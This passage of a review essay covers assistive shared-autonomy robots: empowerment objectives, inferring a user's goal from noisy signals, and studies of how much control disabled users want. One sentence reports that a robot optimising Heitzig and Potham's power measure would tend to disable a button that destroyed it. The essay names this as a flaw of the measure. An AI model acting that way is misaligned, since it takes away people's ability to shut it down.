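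With the toggles, the user can flip one of seven or do nothing at each of three moves, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the user can reach one of the four goals on one of the three moves, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. The robot unlocks the toggles because they allow more histories.

A user's commands can also have a strong influence but the wrong effects. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out that shuffling the keys of a keyboard preserves all the information between key presses and letters, yet makes typing miserable. They added a term that rewards an interface when users' commands are predictable from the situation, on the assumption that a confusing interface makes people erratic. They tested this with 12 people and a mouse whose directions a program had rotated. In under half an hour, the program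 usually settled on either the normal directions or their exact reverse.

Effective empowerment partly solves the problem with the toggles, because toggles that a user never touches don't add to it. But if a user always takes cup A, the machine gets no reward for keeping that cup within reach, because an action that is certain in advance carries no information. Myers and colleagues proved that, over long horizons, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person obtains. However, their proof assumes that the person's values are spread evenly over all possible states, so tea in a cup is no more likely to matter to the person than spilled tea.

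Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting goals instead of states:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they were trying to, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, favours reliable options. Eight goals that the person can certainly achieve still give 3 bits, but four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.5²), or zero. Useless toggles add nothing as long as they are not on the list of goals. The machine therefore needs a list of goals again, though it does not have to guess which one the user wants. It also needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham present theory but no experiments.

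### A weak signal limits what the user can steer

The user has to select an outcome through the same poor input device, however many outcomes the machine makes available. A person who can press or not press a switch at each of three moments can convey at most 3 bits, whether the table holds eight objects or eight hundred. With the decoder from the earlier example, three signals convey at most 0.64 bits, and choosing reliably among eight objects would take at least 15 signals. Once there are more objects than the user's signals can distinguish, clearing a path to more of them does not give the user more control.

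A correct calculation of empowerment includes this limit if the model includes the decoder's errors. Du and colleagues' substitute omits it if the program simulates random arm movements instead of random user signals. Effective empowerment has a related difficulty because the assistant must observe the user's actions. It can do so perfectly in a computer game, but with scalp electrodes it has only the decoder's best guess.

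Ordinary empowerment ignores the user's own errors because it assumes the user acts in the best possible way. Heitzig and Potham include these errors and derive how many options a machine should offer a noisily rational user. When ζ is 2, the best number is about e^β − 1, which gives two options for the shaky user in the earlier example (β = 1.1) and eight for the steadier user (β = 2.2). With two cups, the shaky user has a 75% chance of getting the right one and a score of 0.17 bits, compared with 60% and 0.11 bits with three cups. A robot that followed this rule would sometimes help the user by moving objects out of reach.

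Ignoring some of a user's signals can also give the user more influence over the outcome. Reddy and colleagues examined recordings of people playing the landing game with a copilot that prevented crashes. When players did well, their commands were less closely linked to the craft's next position, because the copilot had discarded many of them. But the commands were more closely linked to the craft's position at the end of the game, since a craft that has not crashed can still go where the pilot wants. The designer therefore has to decide how far ahead to measure the user's influence, which requires some knowledge of what the user is trying to do.

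These arguments have not yet been tested with the people whose signals are weakest. The studies of the landing game, the rotated mouse and the programming assistant do not mention any disabled participants, and the tests on grids and in *Overcooked* used simulated people.

### Commitment closes options

People often have to give up options to get what they want. Before milk goes into the tea, the user can have it with or without, which is 1 bit of empowerment, and adding the milk reduces that to zero. A machine that maximizes empowerment over the next few moments can therefore score higher by leaving the milk in the jug, just as Du and colleagues' copilot could by hovering. Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. A family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but no one would want an assistant that discouraged people from having children.

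The danger is greatest when the machine shares control of the user's own movements. A copilot that can replace the user's commands can stop the user from going to one place and staying there. The assistant on the grid could not do this because it could move only blocks.

Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a robot that never pours the milk makes "tea with milk" unachievable, so it has a reason to obey eventually, though it may check first. In their example, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers the score by 1%. By their formula, acting on the first order scores 0.89, asking for one confirmation scores 0.96, and asking for a second confirmation lowers the score slightly. A drawback of the measure is that, although the robot would usually let the person pause it, it would tend to disable a button that destroyed it, because the person would lose its help for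 good.

### Other people in the room

An assistant that gives its user more options may reduce the options of someone else, such as a partner or carer in the same kitchen. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, either by maximizing the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment ended up lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

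| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The objection is sound, but it applies at least as much to goal inference. In the first two rows, the difference between the methods could be due to chance, and in the last two, empowerment did far less harm. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise.

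They also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one left the bystander better off than the random assistant did, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

A plain sum still lets a large gain for one person outweigh a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's scores so that losses to those with little power count most:

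combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

If two people have 2 bits each and ξ is 1, the combined score is −log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or 1 bit. If one of them drops to 1 bit, that person's term alone is 0.5, so the combined score stays below 1 bit however much the other gains. For both remedies, the machine needs information about what everyone nearby can do, and Yang and colleagues say this may be unrealistic when there are several bystanders.

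## Can a weak signal show what the user wants?

A weak signal can show what the user wants if they can repeat it, because the evidence adds up. The decoder in the earlier three-cup example is right only 60% of the time. If the cups start out equally likely and the program always picks the most likely one, it will be right 77% of the time after five signals, 87% after nine and 94% after 15. The case for goal inference depends on this accumulation. It fails if two goals produce the same signals, and it can fail if the user wants something unusual, wants something the program has not listed, or changes their mind.

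Some useful signals take no deliberate effort. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response that EEG can pick up. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, had devices make movements while users watched, and used these responses to teach the devices which movements were right. *Bayesian learning from multi-way EEG feedback for robot navigation and target identification* applies the idea to finding the target a user has in mind. If a decoder classifies 70% of the responses correctly, each response changes the odds between two targets by a factor of 7/3, and five that agree move even odds to about 69 to one.

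### The hardest pair of goals

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim and colleagues worked out when a robot that acts on such evidence will stop making mistakes. They measure its *regret*, which is how much worse it does over the whole task than a robot that knew the goal from the start. In their experiments, they score each step by the distance to the goal. Regret stops growing if the robot settles on the right goal, but grows for as long as the task lasts if the robot keeps returning to a wrong one.

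Regret depends on which goals the decoder mixes up. A *confusion matrix* shows this, with a row for each goal and a column for each possible output. Here is one for a decoder that has to distinguish four cups:

| User wants | Output "A" | Output "B" | Output "C" | Output "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

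This decoder is right for three cups out of four, so its average accuracy is 75%. But it outputs "C" whether the user wants cup C or cup D. If the two start out equally likely, they will still be equally likely after a thousand signals. The program will pick the wrong cup a quarter of the time, however long it waits.

A second decoder is right only half the time, but it spreads its errors evenly over the other three cups. Each intended cup therefore produces a different pattern of outputs, so repeated signals make it clearer which cup the user wants. By Kim and colleagues' formula, the chance of picking the wrong cup is below 25% after 27 signals and below 1% after 61.

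The formula uses *Chernoff information*, a measure of how easily repeated signals can separate two goals:

Γ(i, j) = −ln [min over s of Σ C(i, m)^(1−s) × C(j, m)^s]

C(i, m) is the probability of output m when the user wants goal i. The sum runs over all outputs and measures how much the two rows overlap, and s is the number between 0 and 1 that makes the sum smallest. If the rows are identical, as for cups C and D, the sum is 1 and Γ is 0. For two cups in the three-cup example, s is ½ and the sum is √(0.6 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.6) + 0.2, or 0.89, so Γ is 0.11.

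After n signals, the chance that a particular wrong goal looks at least as likely as the right one is at most e^(−nΓ). In the three-cup example this is 0.89ⁿ, which shrinks quickly enough to have a finite total over all future steps:

expected steps spent on one wrong goal ≤ 1 / (e^Γ − 1)

That comes to 8.3 steps for each wrong cup. With two wrong cups, the robot will spend at most 17 steps on average pursuing them, even if the task lasts for hours.

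Kim and colleagues' theorem follows from this. Total regret stays below a fixed limit if no two rows of the matrix are identical. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to time, whatever the decoder's average accuracy. The most important number is therefore Γ for the pair of goals that is hardest to tell apart.

The limit may still be too high to be very reassuring. If the signals in the three-cup example arrive at only one step in five, the limit rises from 17 wrong steps to 91. It also rises steeply when two rows are nearly identical. Kim and colleagues built five decoders for four goals. All were 50% accurate, but each made one pair of goals harder to tell apart than the decoder before it. Total regret over 600 simulated steps was 22.7 with the first decoder and 162.6 with the last.

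The exact theorem applies to robots that always commit to the most likely goal. A robot that considers all the probabilities, as in hindsight optimization, can limit the damage. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) proves that help based on all the probabilities has lower expected regret than help based on the best guess, if different goals call for different help.

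### Two EEG decoders with equal scores

The two EEG decoders mentioned earlier used recordings from one person, and both scored 35.1% in validation. Kim and colleagues then measured the decoders' errors in a separate session and simulated a robot that made the same kinds of errors while reaching for one of four goals. Over 600 steps, total regret averaged 11.3 with the first decoder and 108.8 with the second. The formula had ranked the decoders correctly from the validation trials alone, giving limits of 99.4 wrong steps for the first and 170.5 for the second.

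However, the decoders' accuracies also differed in the later session, at 48.3% and 34.7%. With only 57 validation trials, the standard error of an accuracy score is about six percentage points, so the decoders may have differed in true accuracy even though they tied in validation. The example shows that a small validation test can mislead, and that the confusion matrix may reveal a problem that the average doesn't. It doesn't show that two decoders with the same accuracy in use can differ almost tenfold in regret. The five constructed decoders are better evidence that accuracy alone can mislead.

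Kim and colleagues also looked for cases in which their measure should add little. In pairs of decoders with nearly equal accuracy, they checked whether the measure identified the one with more regret. When the decoders used different kinds of measurement, such as muscle activity and hand posture, it did so for 77% of the pairs on average. When all the decoders used the same kind of EEG features, it did so for only 56%, barely better than guessing. In a test with muscle signals alone, accuracy predicted regret better than the measure did.

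Decoders that use the same signal source tend to confuse the same goals, so the more accurate one is usually also better at separating the hardest pair. An engineer choosing between two EEG decoders can therefore rely mostly on accuracy, given enough trials. The hardest pair matters more when choosing between different sources, such as gaze and brain signals. Three options that the decoder can separate may also serve the user better than four that include a pair it can't tell apart.

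### When repeated signals add little

The theorem assumes that the program has a complete list of goals, that the user keeps to one of them, that engineers have measured the decoder's error rates correctly, and that each signal adds independent evidence. If one muscle twitch produces three "A"s in a row, the program counts them as three independent signals and gives cup A a probability of 0.93, when the evidence supports only 0.60. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that successive brain signals can be strongly correlated, which makes evidence accumulate more slowly than the formula implies.

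The theorem also requires that the signals not depend on what the robot does. This excludes the brain responses to a machine's mistakes described above. It also excludes most joystick steering, because people push the joystick according to where the arm is. The theorem therefore applies much better to a decoder that repeatedly outputs a goal than to a joystick.

Liu and colleagues tested their assistant, Casper, on recordings of people steering a robot with a joystick. Casper identified the next task more accurately when it received a longer stretch of steering, but the gains levelled off after about 100 time steps, possibly because later movements mostly repeated what the earlier ones had shown.

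### When the prior outweighs the user

Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes that all goals are equally likely at the start. In practice, a program can often do better by learning what people usually want. Suppose the decoder is the same as before, but the program has learned that the user takes cup B 80% of the time and each of the other cups 10%. Today the user wants cup A.

| Signals so far | Cup A | Cup B | Cup C |
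|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| A, A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| A, A, A | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

As in the earlier example of a learned prior, one correctly decoded signal is not enough. Even after two, cup A is barely ahead.

If the arm sets off after a single signal, it will go to cup B whatever that signal is. Its average success rate is then 80%, compared with 60% if it started from equal probabilities. But the user's chance of getting cup A when they want it falls from 60% to zero.

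Enough further signals can overcome the prior. The program starts with odds of eight to one for cup B over cup A, and each "A" cuts them by a factor of three, so it takes about two more "A"s than "B"s to make the two cups equally likely. The decoder produces an average of only 0.4 more "A"s than "B"s per signal, so this takes about five signals. If the starting odds against cup A were 900 to one, it would take about 15.

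A reliable signal is much harder for a prior to outweigh. With a decoder that is right 98% of the time and splits its errors evenly, one "A" would raise cup A from 0.10 to 0.92. One press of a dependable switch can overcome a prior that a person with a noisy EEG signal may be unable to overcome. People with the weakest signals gain most from a good prior, because it spares them effort, but they are also the least able to correct a bad one.

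It therefore matters whose habits the prior describes. A prior based on the user's own past choices favours things that this person has wanted. Newer systems often rely instead on what people commonly do. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who moves a jar of pasta toward both a laptop and a cooking pot. Casper should infer that the user wants to pour the pasta into the pot, even if the laptop is closer. That is sensible for pouring, but a user who only wants to put the jar down beside the laptop may have to refuse the suggestion.

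Training data can have a similar effect. The model that Jia and colleagues trained to describe a user's goal scored 0.90 for similarity to the correct description when its training data had included the descriptions of both the action and the goal, but 0.72 when it had included neither. The best of the other models scored about 0.57 and 0.56 in the same two cases, so the unfamiliar goals were probably not much harder. The drop suggests that such a model will be less dependable for people who want things its training examples did not include, although an unfamiliar description is not necessarily an unusual wish.

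A prior of zero is the worst case, because no number of signals can raise it. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, have a language model propose goals repeatedly and use the frequency of each goal as its prior. Once new proposals rarely add a new goal, the program stops and drops any goal that the model has proposed only once. Suppose a user has picked up a sponge, and 12 of 20 proposals are to clean the plate, seven are to wipe the table and one is to put the sponge in the microwave. The first two goals get priors of 0.63 and 0.37, and the microwave goal is dropped. Some people do heat a damp sponge to disinfect it, but the program could not infer that goal unless the model proposed it more than once in a later run.

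### When the goal is missing from the list

If the user's goal is not on the program's list, the program may become almost certain of a wrong one. Bayes' rule requires the probabilities of the listed goals to add up to one, even if none of them fits. Suppose the user is reaching for an unlisted spoon, and each centimetre of detour adds one unit of penalty in the detour formula from policy blending. So far, the path would be a 60-centimetre detour if they wanted cup A, and 65 centimetres if they wanted cup B. Both goals explain the path very poorly, but cup A is e⁵, or 148, times more likely than cup B, so the program gives it a probability of 0.99.

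Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated this problem and proposed a remedy. Their program also estimates how well the best goal explains the user's movements in absolute terms. Leaving out a constant that they add to the penalty, the estimate is

confidence = (number of updates × directions of movement) / (2 × detour penalty)

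machine's share of control = 1 − 1/confidence, or zero if confidence is below 1

This confidence is an estimate of β in the noisily rational model. After 20 updates with an arm that moves in three directions, a 60-centimetre detour gives a confidence of 60/120, or 0.5, so the user keeps full control. With a detour of only 5 centimetres on the way to cup A, confidence would be 6 and the machine's share of control would be 0.83.

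Eleven people tested the method by steering a simulated arm from a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the program helped about as much as policy blending did. When the goal was not on the list, participants needed significantly less effort than with blending and followed the intended path more closely. Their results were about the same as with no help, as intended. Participants could also add a new task to the list by demonstrating it five times. For a complex new task, pouring from a cup, this made the arm significantly easier to use than it was under direct control.

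Zurek and colleagues argue that any program that sets its help by the goals' probabilities alone can make the original error. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) infer the goal from gaze and arm movement and adjust the help according to the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when several goals are plausible. In the spoon example, the entropy is only 0.06 bits, so a rule of this kind would give nearly full help toward the wrong object.

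The remedy has a serious weakness for people with poor signals. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy user with a familiar goal can look like someone with a new one. A person whose tremor adds 60 centimetres of detour on the way to cup A would also get a confidence of 0.5 and no help. The program could allow for larger detours once it learned how the user normally moves, but it would then be slower to notice a missing goal. Handing back control also helps only users who can steer, as with Casper.

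### Lists from a camera

A program can avoid leaving out some possible goals by building its list from what is in front of the robot. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera on a robot arm's wrist. Their program groups the points the camera measures into objects and treats each object as a possible goal. It then blends its commands with the user's, giving its own a share of at most 0.8. The method is "zero-shot" because it needs no examples of the task.

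Belsare and colleagues tested their camera-based program with eighteen people using a joystick. They compared it with direct control and with an assistant that used a fixed list of objects. In one task, the target stood behind two other objects, and the fixed list contained only those two. The fixed-list assistant kept pulling the arm toward the wrong objects, and participants did significantly worse with it than with direct control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their frustration at 5.3 with the fixed-list assistant, 2.1 with the camera-based program and 1.6 with direct control. One participant thought the fixed-list assistant made the task impossible. In a simpler task, where the list was complete, the fixed-list assistant worked about as well as the camera-based program.

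In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) tested a program that looks for places the gripper could grasp. They ran it on recordings of one operator making tea, fetching medicine and packing belongings. The correct target was among the program's candidates in all 20 steps. On average, the program settled on it after 3.7 seconds, about 50 seconds before the operator tried to grasp anything. That would leave plenty of time to help, though the robot gave no assistance in the experiment.

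In three of the steps, the program picked the right object from the outset, so it had inferred the answer from the scene before the operator's movement could help. In one of these steps, the object was a tea bag among others that looked much the same. The program then kept changing its prediction and was right for only 67% of the remaining time. Similar objects close together pose the same kind of problem for a camera as Kim and colleagues' hardest pair, because the scene cannot show which one the user prefers.

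A list of objects also leaves out most of what people do with them. A camera can find the cup, but the user may want to drink from it, move it out of the way or hand it to someone. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines a person's actions with what they say. After a request for a quick Italian dinner, the robot fetches pasta and then asks whether the person wants red or white sauce. It asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. The robot can infer a much wider range of goals this way, but the person has to be able to describe them, which is slow or impossible for many of the users who need goal inference most.

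### When the goal changes midway

Evidence for an old goal can make a program slow to recognize a new one. Suppose the program in the three-cup example receives ten "A"s while the user wants cup A, and the user then decides to take cup B. The odds of cup A over cup B are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one. The arm will keep going to the wrong cup until cup B becomes more likely, which takes 11 "B"s in a row.

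Fu and colleagues deal with this by updating the list during the task, so that opening an oven leads the language model to propose putting food into it. They also cap the probability of any goal at 0.95. If the other two cups share the remaining 0.05 equally, the odds of cup A over cup B cannot exceed 38 to one, and four "B"s in a row are enough to make B more likely than A.

Their program also gives no help if, for every listed goal, the user's push points more than 90 degrees away from the movement the program would make. This test catches only large disagreements, so a user heading for an unlisted object 60 degrees to one side of a listed one would pass it. Such an error does limited harm because the machine's share is only 0.1 and it helps only when a goal's probability exceeds 0.8.

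Twelve people recruited on a university campus tried the system with a joystick, and 11 preferred it to direct control and two other assistants, including Casper. With the system, they succeeded about as often and took about as long as with direct control, but spent less of that time steering. Some complained that Casper kept interrupting with wrong predictions. The study supports combining flexible lists with weak assistance for people who can steer. Someone who depends on the machine for most of the movement would need much stronger assistance, which would make a wrong goal harder to resist.

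The right cap on certainty depends on how noisy the user's signals are. A lower cap lets the program respond faster when the user changes their mind, but it also makes the program follow more of the decoder's mistakes. The decoder in the example outputs "B" for 20% of the signals meant for cup A. With a cap of 0.8, two "B"s in a row are enough to make the program switch to cup B, and if the user still wants cup A, any two signals have a one-in-25 chance of both being decoded as "B". With a cap of 0.95, the switch takes four "B"s in a row, and the chance that four signals are all wrong is one in 625.

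## Do users prefer better performance or more control?

A program can identify the right goal and still give help that the user does not want. In Javdani and colleagues' studies, people worked faster with assistance but felt less in control, and their preferences were mixed. Researchers often conclude from such results that users will give up some performance to keep control. If that is right, a program that minimises time and effort is optimising for the wrong thing. But the evidence comes from small studies, and two of the best known included no group of disabled users.

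### Manual and automatic control over three weeks

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010), which many later papers cite, compared two ways of controlling a robot arm. The arm was built for wheelchairs but stood beside them in the study. All ten participants had a spinal cord injury in the neck, on average for almost 17 years, and most could not pick up any of the test objects unaided. Each was randomly assigned to manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the user moved and turned the gripper one direction at a time. In automatic mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera picture and the arm grasped it. Everyone practised with six objects on a high and a low shelf, for one to two hours a week over three weeks.

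The automatic mode needed far fewer clicks than the manual mode. It was also faster overall, but figures in *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, show that this speed advantage came from the low shelf, where objects were harder to reach. The manual group got faster with practice, while the automatic group's times hardly changed. By the end, the two groups took about equally long, according to *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), so the automatic mode's remaining advantage was mostly that it took less effort.

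Participants then rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3.

| Average rating | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Overall | 2.19 | 2.00 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that people were more satisfied with what they could do themselves, but the study was too small to support this. With five people in each group, the standard error of the overall difference would be about 0.3, so a gap of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. The participants also rated only the mode they had used, so we cannot tell from the scores which of the two they would have chosen. The safest conclusion is that saving people most of the clicks did not clearly raise their satisfaction.

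The team also found a strong negative correlation between satisfaction and the number of clicks in the automatic group (r = −0.90), but only a weak one in the manual group (r = −0.30). They inferred that people forgive their own poor performance more readily than a machine's. That is plausible, but correlations from groups this small can differ this much by chance.

### Users who set the amount of help

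Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people tune policy blending. Thirteen uninjured participants and four with a spinal cord injury used a joystick to position a robot arm for grasping an object or scooping from a bowl. Each participant first tried direct control and three fixed levels of help, so they knew what the highest level could do. They then asked an operator for "more" or "a little less" help until they were satisfied, which took about ten minutes. The operator adjusted three numbers: the confidence the program needed to start helping, the confidence it needed to give the most help, and the highest arbitration weight.

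Each participant tuned the help once for each task, giving 34 settings. In seven cases, the chosen setting was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error, and in 14 it needed more mode changes. Gopinath and colleagues took this as a sign that people were not simply minimising time or effort.

The seven cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team timed only three attempts at each setting and one standard error is a small margin. If the chosen setting and maximum help had been equally fast, chance alone would have produced between five and nine such cases.

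The change between the first task and the second is more informative. Participants without injuries reduced the help (p = 0.006), although they performed worse as a result, while those with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.020) and got faster. The participants who wanted to do more themselves were therefore the ones who needed the arm least. Four injured participants are too few to settle the question, but their choices don't support the idea that disabled users in particular will give up performance for control.

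### A robot that feeds its user

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a feeding robot with ten people who had mobility impairments. Another eight watched videos of it online. In every mode, participants could choose which piece of fruit they wanted. With "low autonomy", they also chose how the robot speared the fruit, how it brought the fruit to the mouth and when. Each of three "partial autonomy" modes left one of these decisions to the robot. Participants had used a fully autonomous mode in an earlier part of the study. In some trials, the team made the robot fail once and then recover.

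Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between low and partial autonomy. They felt that low autonomy took more effort than full autonomy, but handing over a single decision did not noticeably reduce the effort, so they gained little from partial autonomy.

Even with low autonomy, the robot in this study planned and carried out every movement, so participants were not choosing between autonomy and steering the robot themselves. One participant, who had his own robot arm, estimated that steering one piece of fruit to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes, while the study's trials averaged a minute and a half. The comparison also favoured the user's decisions. The team had tuned the robot so that either way of spearing the fruit would work, and only the automatic decisions ever failed.

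Participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up the food about 30% of the time and failing to deliver it about 25% of the time. The six with the most severe limitations gave higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four (p < 0.03). They also found the robot more useful in general, so their ratings may partly reflect greater need. One of them, paralysed from the top of the neck, wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else except its speed. Another participant preferred autonomy but wanted the robot to ask what to do after a failure.

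These comments suggest that "control" is too broad a word. A person may insist on choosing the food and the pace without wanting to steer the fork. The complaints about full autonomy in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study also suggest this.

### What wheelchair users ask for

Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, asked 24 wheelchair users how much automation they wanted. Twenty had limited arm and hand function, three had none, and one had full function. The participants used a robot arm at a rehabilitation and care trade fair to move an object from a shelf to a basket. The program suggested directions of movement, and users chose among them with head movements, a joystick or buttons.

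Afterwards, participants rated their preferred level of automation from 0 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. They said they valued their independence from technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes earlier interviews and home observations for the same project, which found that people were wary of autonomous robots' failures and wanted to remain in control at all times. They also wanted time alone without a carer, which a more capable robot could give them.

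This is the best direct evidence that disabled people want a balance, but most of the participants had never faced that choice. Fourteen had no experience with an assistive arm, and the study did not let anyone try full automation. Participants had also just used a system from the middle of the scale, and people who are unsure often pick the midpoint.

### Measuring the sense of agency

The *sense of agency* is a person's experience of causing and controlling what happens. With a communication aid, it includes the feeling that a sentence is one's own. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. They can also have people press a key and estimate the delay before something happens, because people tend to judge the delay as shorter when they caused the event, an effect called *intentional binding*.

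One leading explanation of the sense of agency, the *comparator model*, is that people compare what they expect an action to do with what happens, and feel less agency when there is a noticeable mismatch. If a user pushes right and the robot arm turns left, the movement should therefore feel less like the user's own.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 24 people from a general sample, most of them aged 30 or under. Participants steered a robot's gripper to a small can with a joystick while a program blended in its own direction, with an arbitration weight α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They did not know the weight. The arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, so even at α = 1 they decided when it moved. After each of five trials, they rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling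 the movement of the robot arm", on a five-point scale.

The more the machine contributed (higher α), the lower people rated their sense of agency. The gripper also took a shorter path with more help, and across 120 trials longer paths went with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52), a correlation that accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Much of it may arise because raising α both shortens the path and weakens agency, so it does not mean that an efficient movement feels less like one's own. In some trials with high α, people took a nearly optimal path and still rated their agency above neutral.

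Questionnaires interrupt the task, so Collier and colleagues looked for a measure that a program could calculate while the arm is moving. They proposed the *disagreement angle*, the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the arm took:

θ = arctan2(|executed × user|, executed · user)

Suppose the user pushes straight ahead and the machine wants to go 60 degrees to the right at the same speed. The blended command gives these angles:

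| α | Disagreement angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 14° |
| 0.5 | 30° |
| 0.75 | 46° |
| 1 | 60° |

If the user and the machine both steer straight ahead, the angle is zero whatever α is. A machine could therefore have a large share of control without weakening the user's sense of agency, provided it moves the way the user is pushing. In the experiment, large average angles occurred mostly in trials where participants rated their agency below neutral. A program could monitor the angle and reduce α when the angle grows, much as Muelling and colleagues raised the user's share when the two commands differed greatly.

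The disagreement angle may be misleading when signals are noisy, because it compares the arm's movement with the signal the machine received. Suppose a tremor sends the joystick 30 degrees to the left of where the user meant to push, and the machine fully corrects the error. The angle is 30 degrees, although the arm moves as the user expected. Without the correction, the angle would be zero, but the arm would go the wrong way. A program designed to keep the angle small could therefore fail to make the correction that gives this user control.

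### A dial that few people turned

Collier and colleagues then gave the same participants a dial that let them set α at any time. Everyone made eight attempts to grasp either a thin bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and the team told them that speed did not matter. The dial started at 0.5 each time.

The average dial setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, but this may not reflect a preference for sharing control equally. The setting did not change at all during two thirds of the trials, and only 15.6% included a change large enough for people to notice. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced the result and that using the dial during a task may have been too demanding. It would be even more demanding for someone who struggles to operate a joystick.

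When people chose an extreme, they usually chose more help. The average setting was around 1 (full help) in about 39 trials and 0 (no help) in only nine, even though these participants had reported the weakest sense of agency when the machine contributed most. A low sense of agency therefore doesn't imply that people dislike the help. They may have accepted it because the arm had the right goal and stopped whenever they released the joystick. The team warns against applying the results to disabled people, whose experience of agency may differ.

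### Who programs the robot

The machine's share of a movement is only one influence on the sense of agency. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked who else was involved. They showed 21 people recruited at a university a 90-second video of a household robot and described four versions of it. The participants, all aged 18 to 34, answered six questions about how much agency they would feel with each version. From the answers, the team fitted this formula:

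agency = 3.37 − 0.87 × autonomous − 2.00 × third party + 0.98 × both

Each term is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. "Third party" covers a manufacturer that programs the robot and a professional who operates it remotely.

| Version of the robot | Predicted agency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| It acts alone, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
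| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

A third party's involvement lowered agency more than twice as much as the robot's autonomy did. Once a third party was in charge, whether the robot acted alone made almost no difference. Trusting the third party added 1.25 points, which would put the remotely operated robot level with the one the user had taught.

Yang and colleagues recommend user-programmed robots to combine autonomy with a sense of control. The idea is promising, although the predicted rating of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale. The approach also assumes that the user can teach the robot by demonstration and take over when it goes wrong. Someone who cannot steer a robot arm well may again depend on a caregiver to give the demonstrations.

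The same participants ranked the four robots for tasks with different risks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred a robot that acted alone. For fetching medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Some participants ranked the steered robot lower because they doubted their ability to control it. That doubt would matter much more to a person who can give only sparse or noisy signals, who might be safer with a robot that could handle the medicine reliably.

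### Robots in people's homes

Longer use at home shows which controls a person keeps using after a demonstration. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, first had six people with motor impairments eat a meal with their robot on a university campus. Users generally rated the robot above a caregiver for control and independence. One of the six, a 43-year-old man with a spinal cord injury high in the neck, then used it at home for ten meals over five days.

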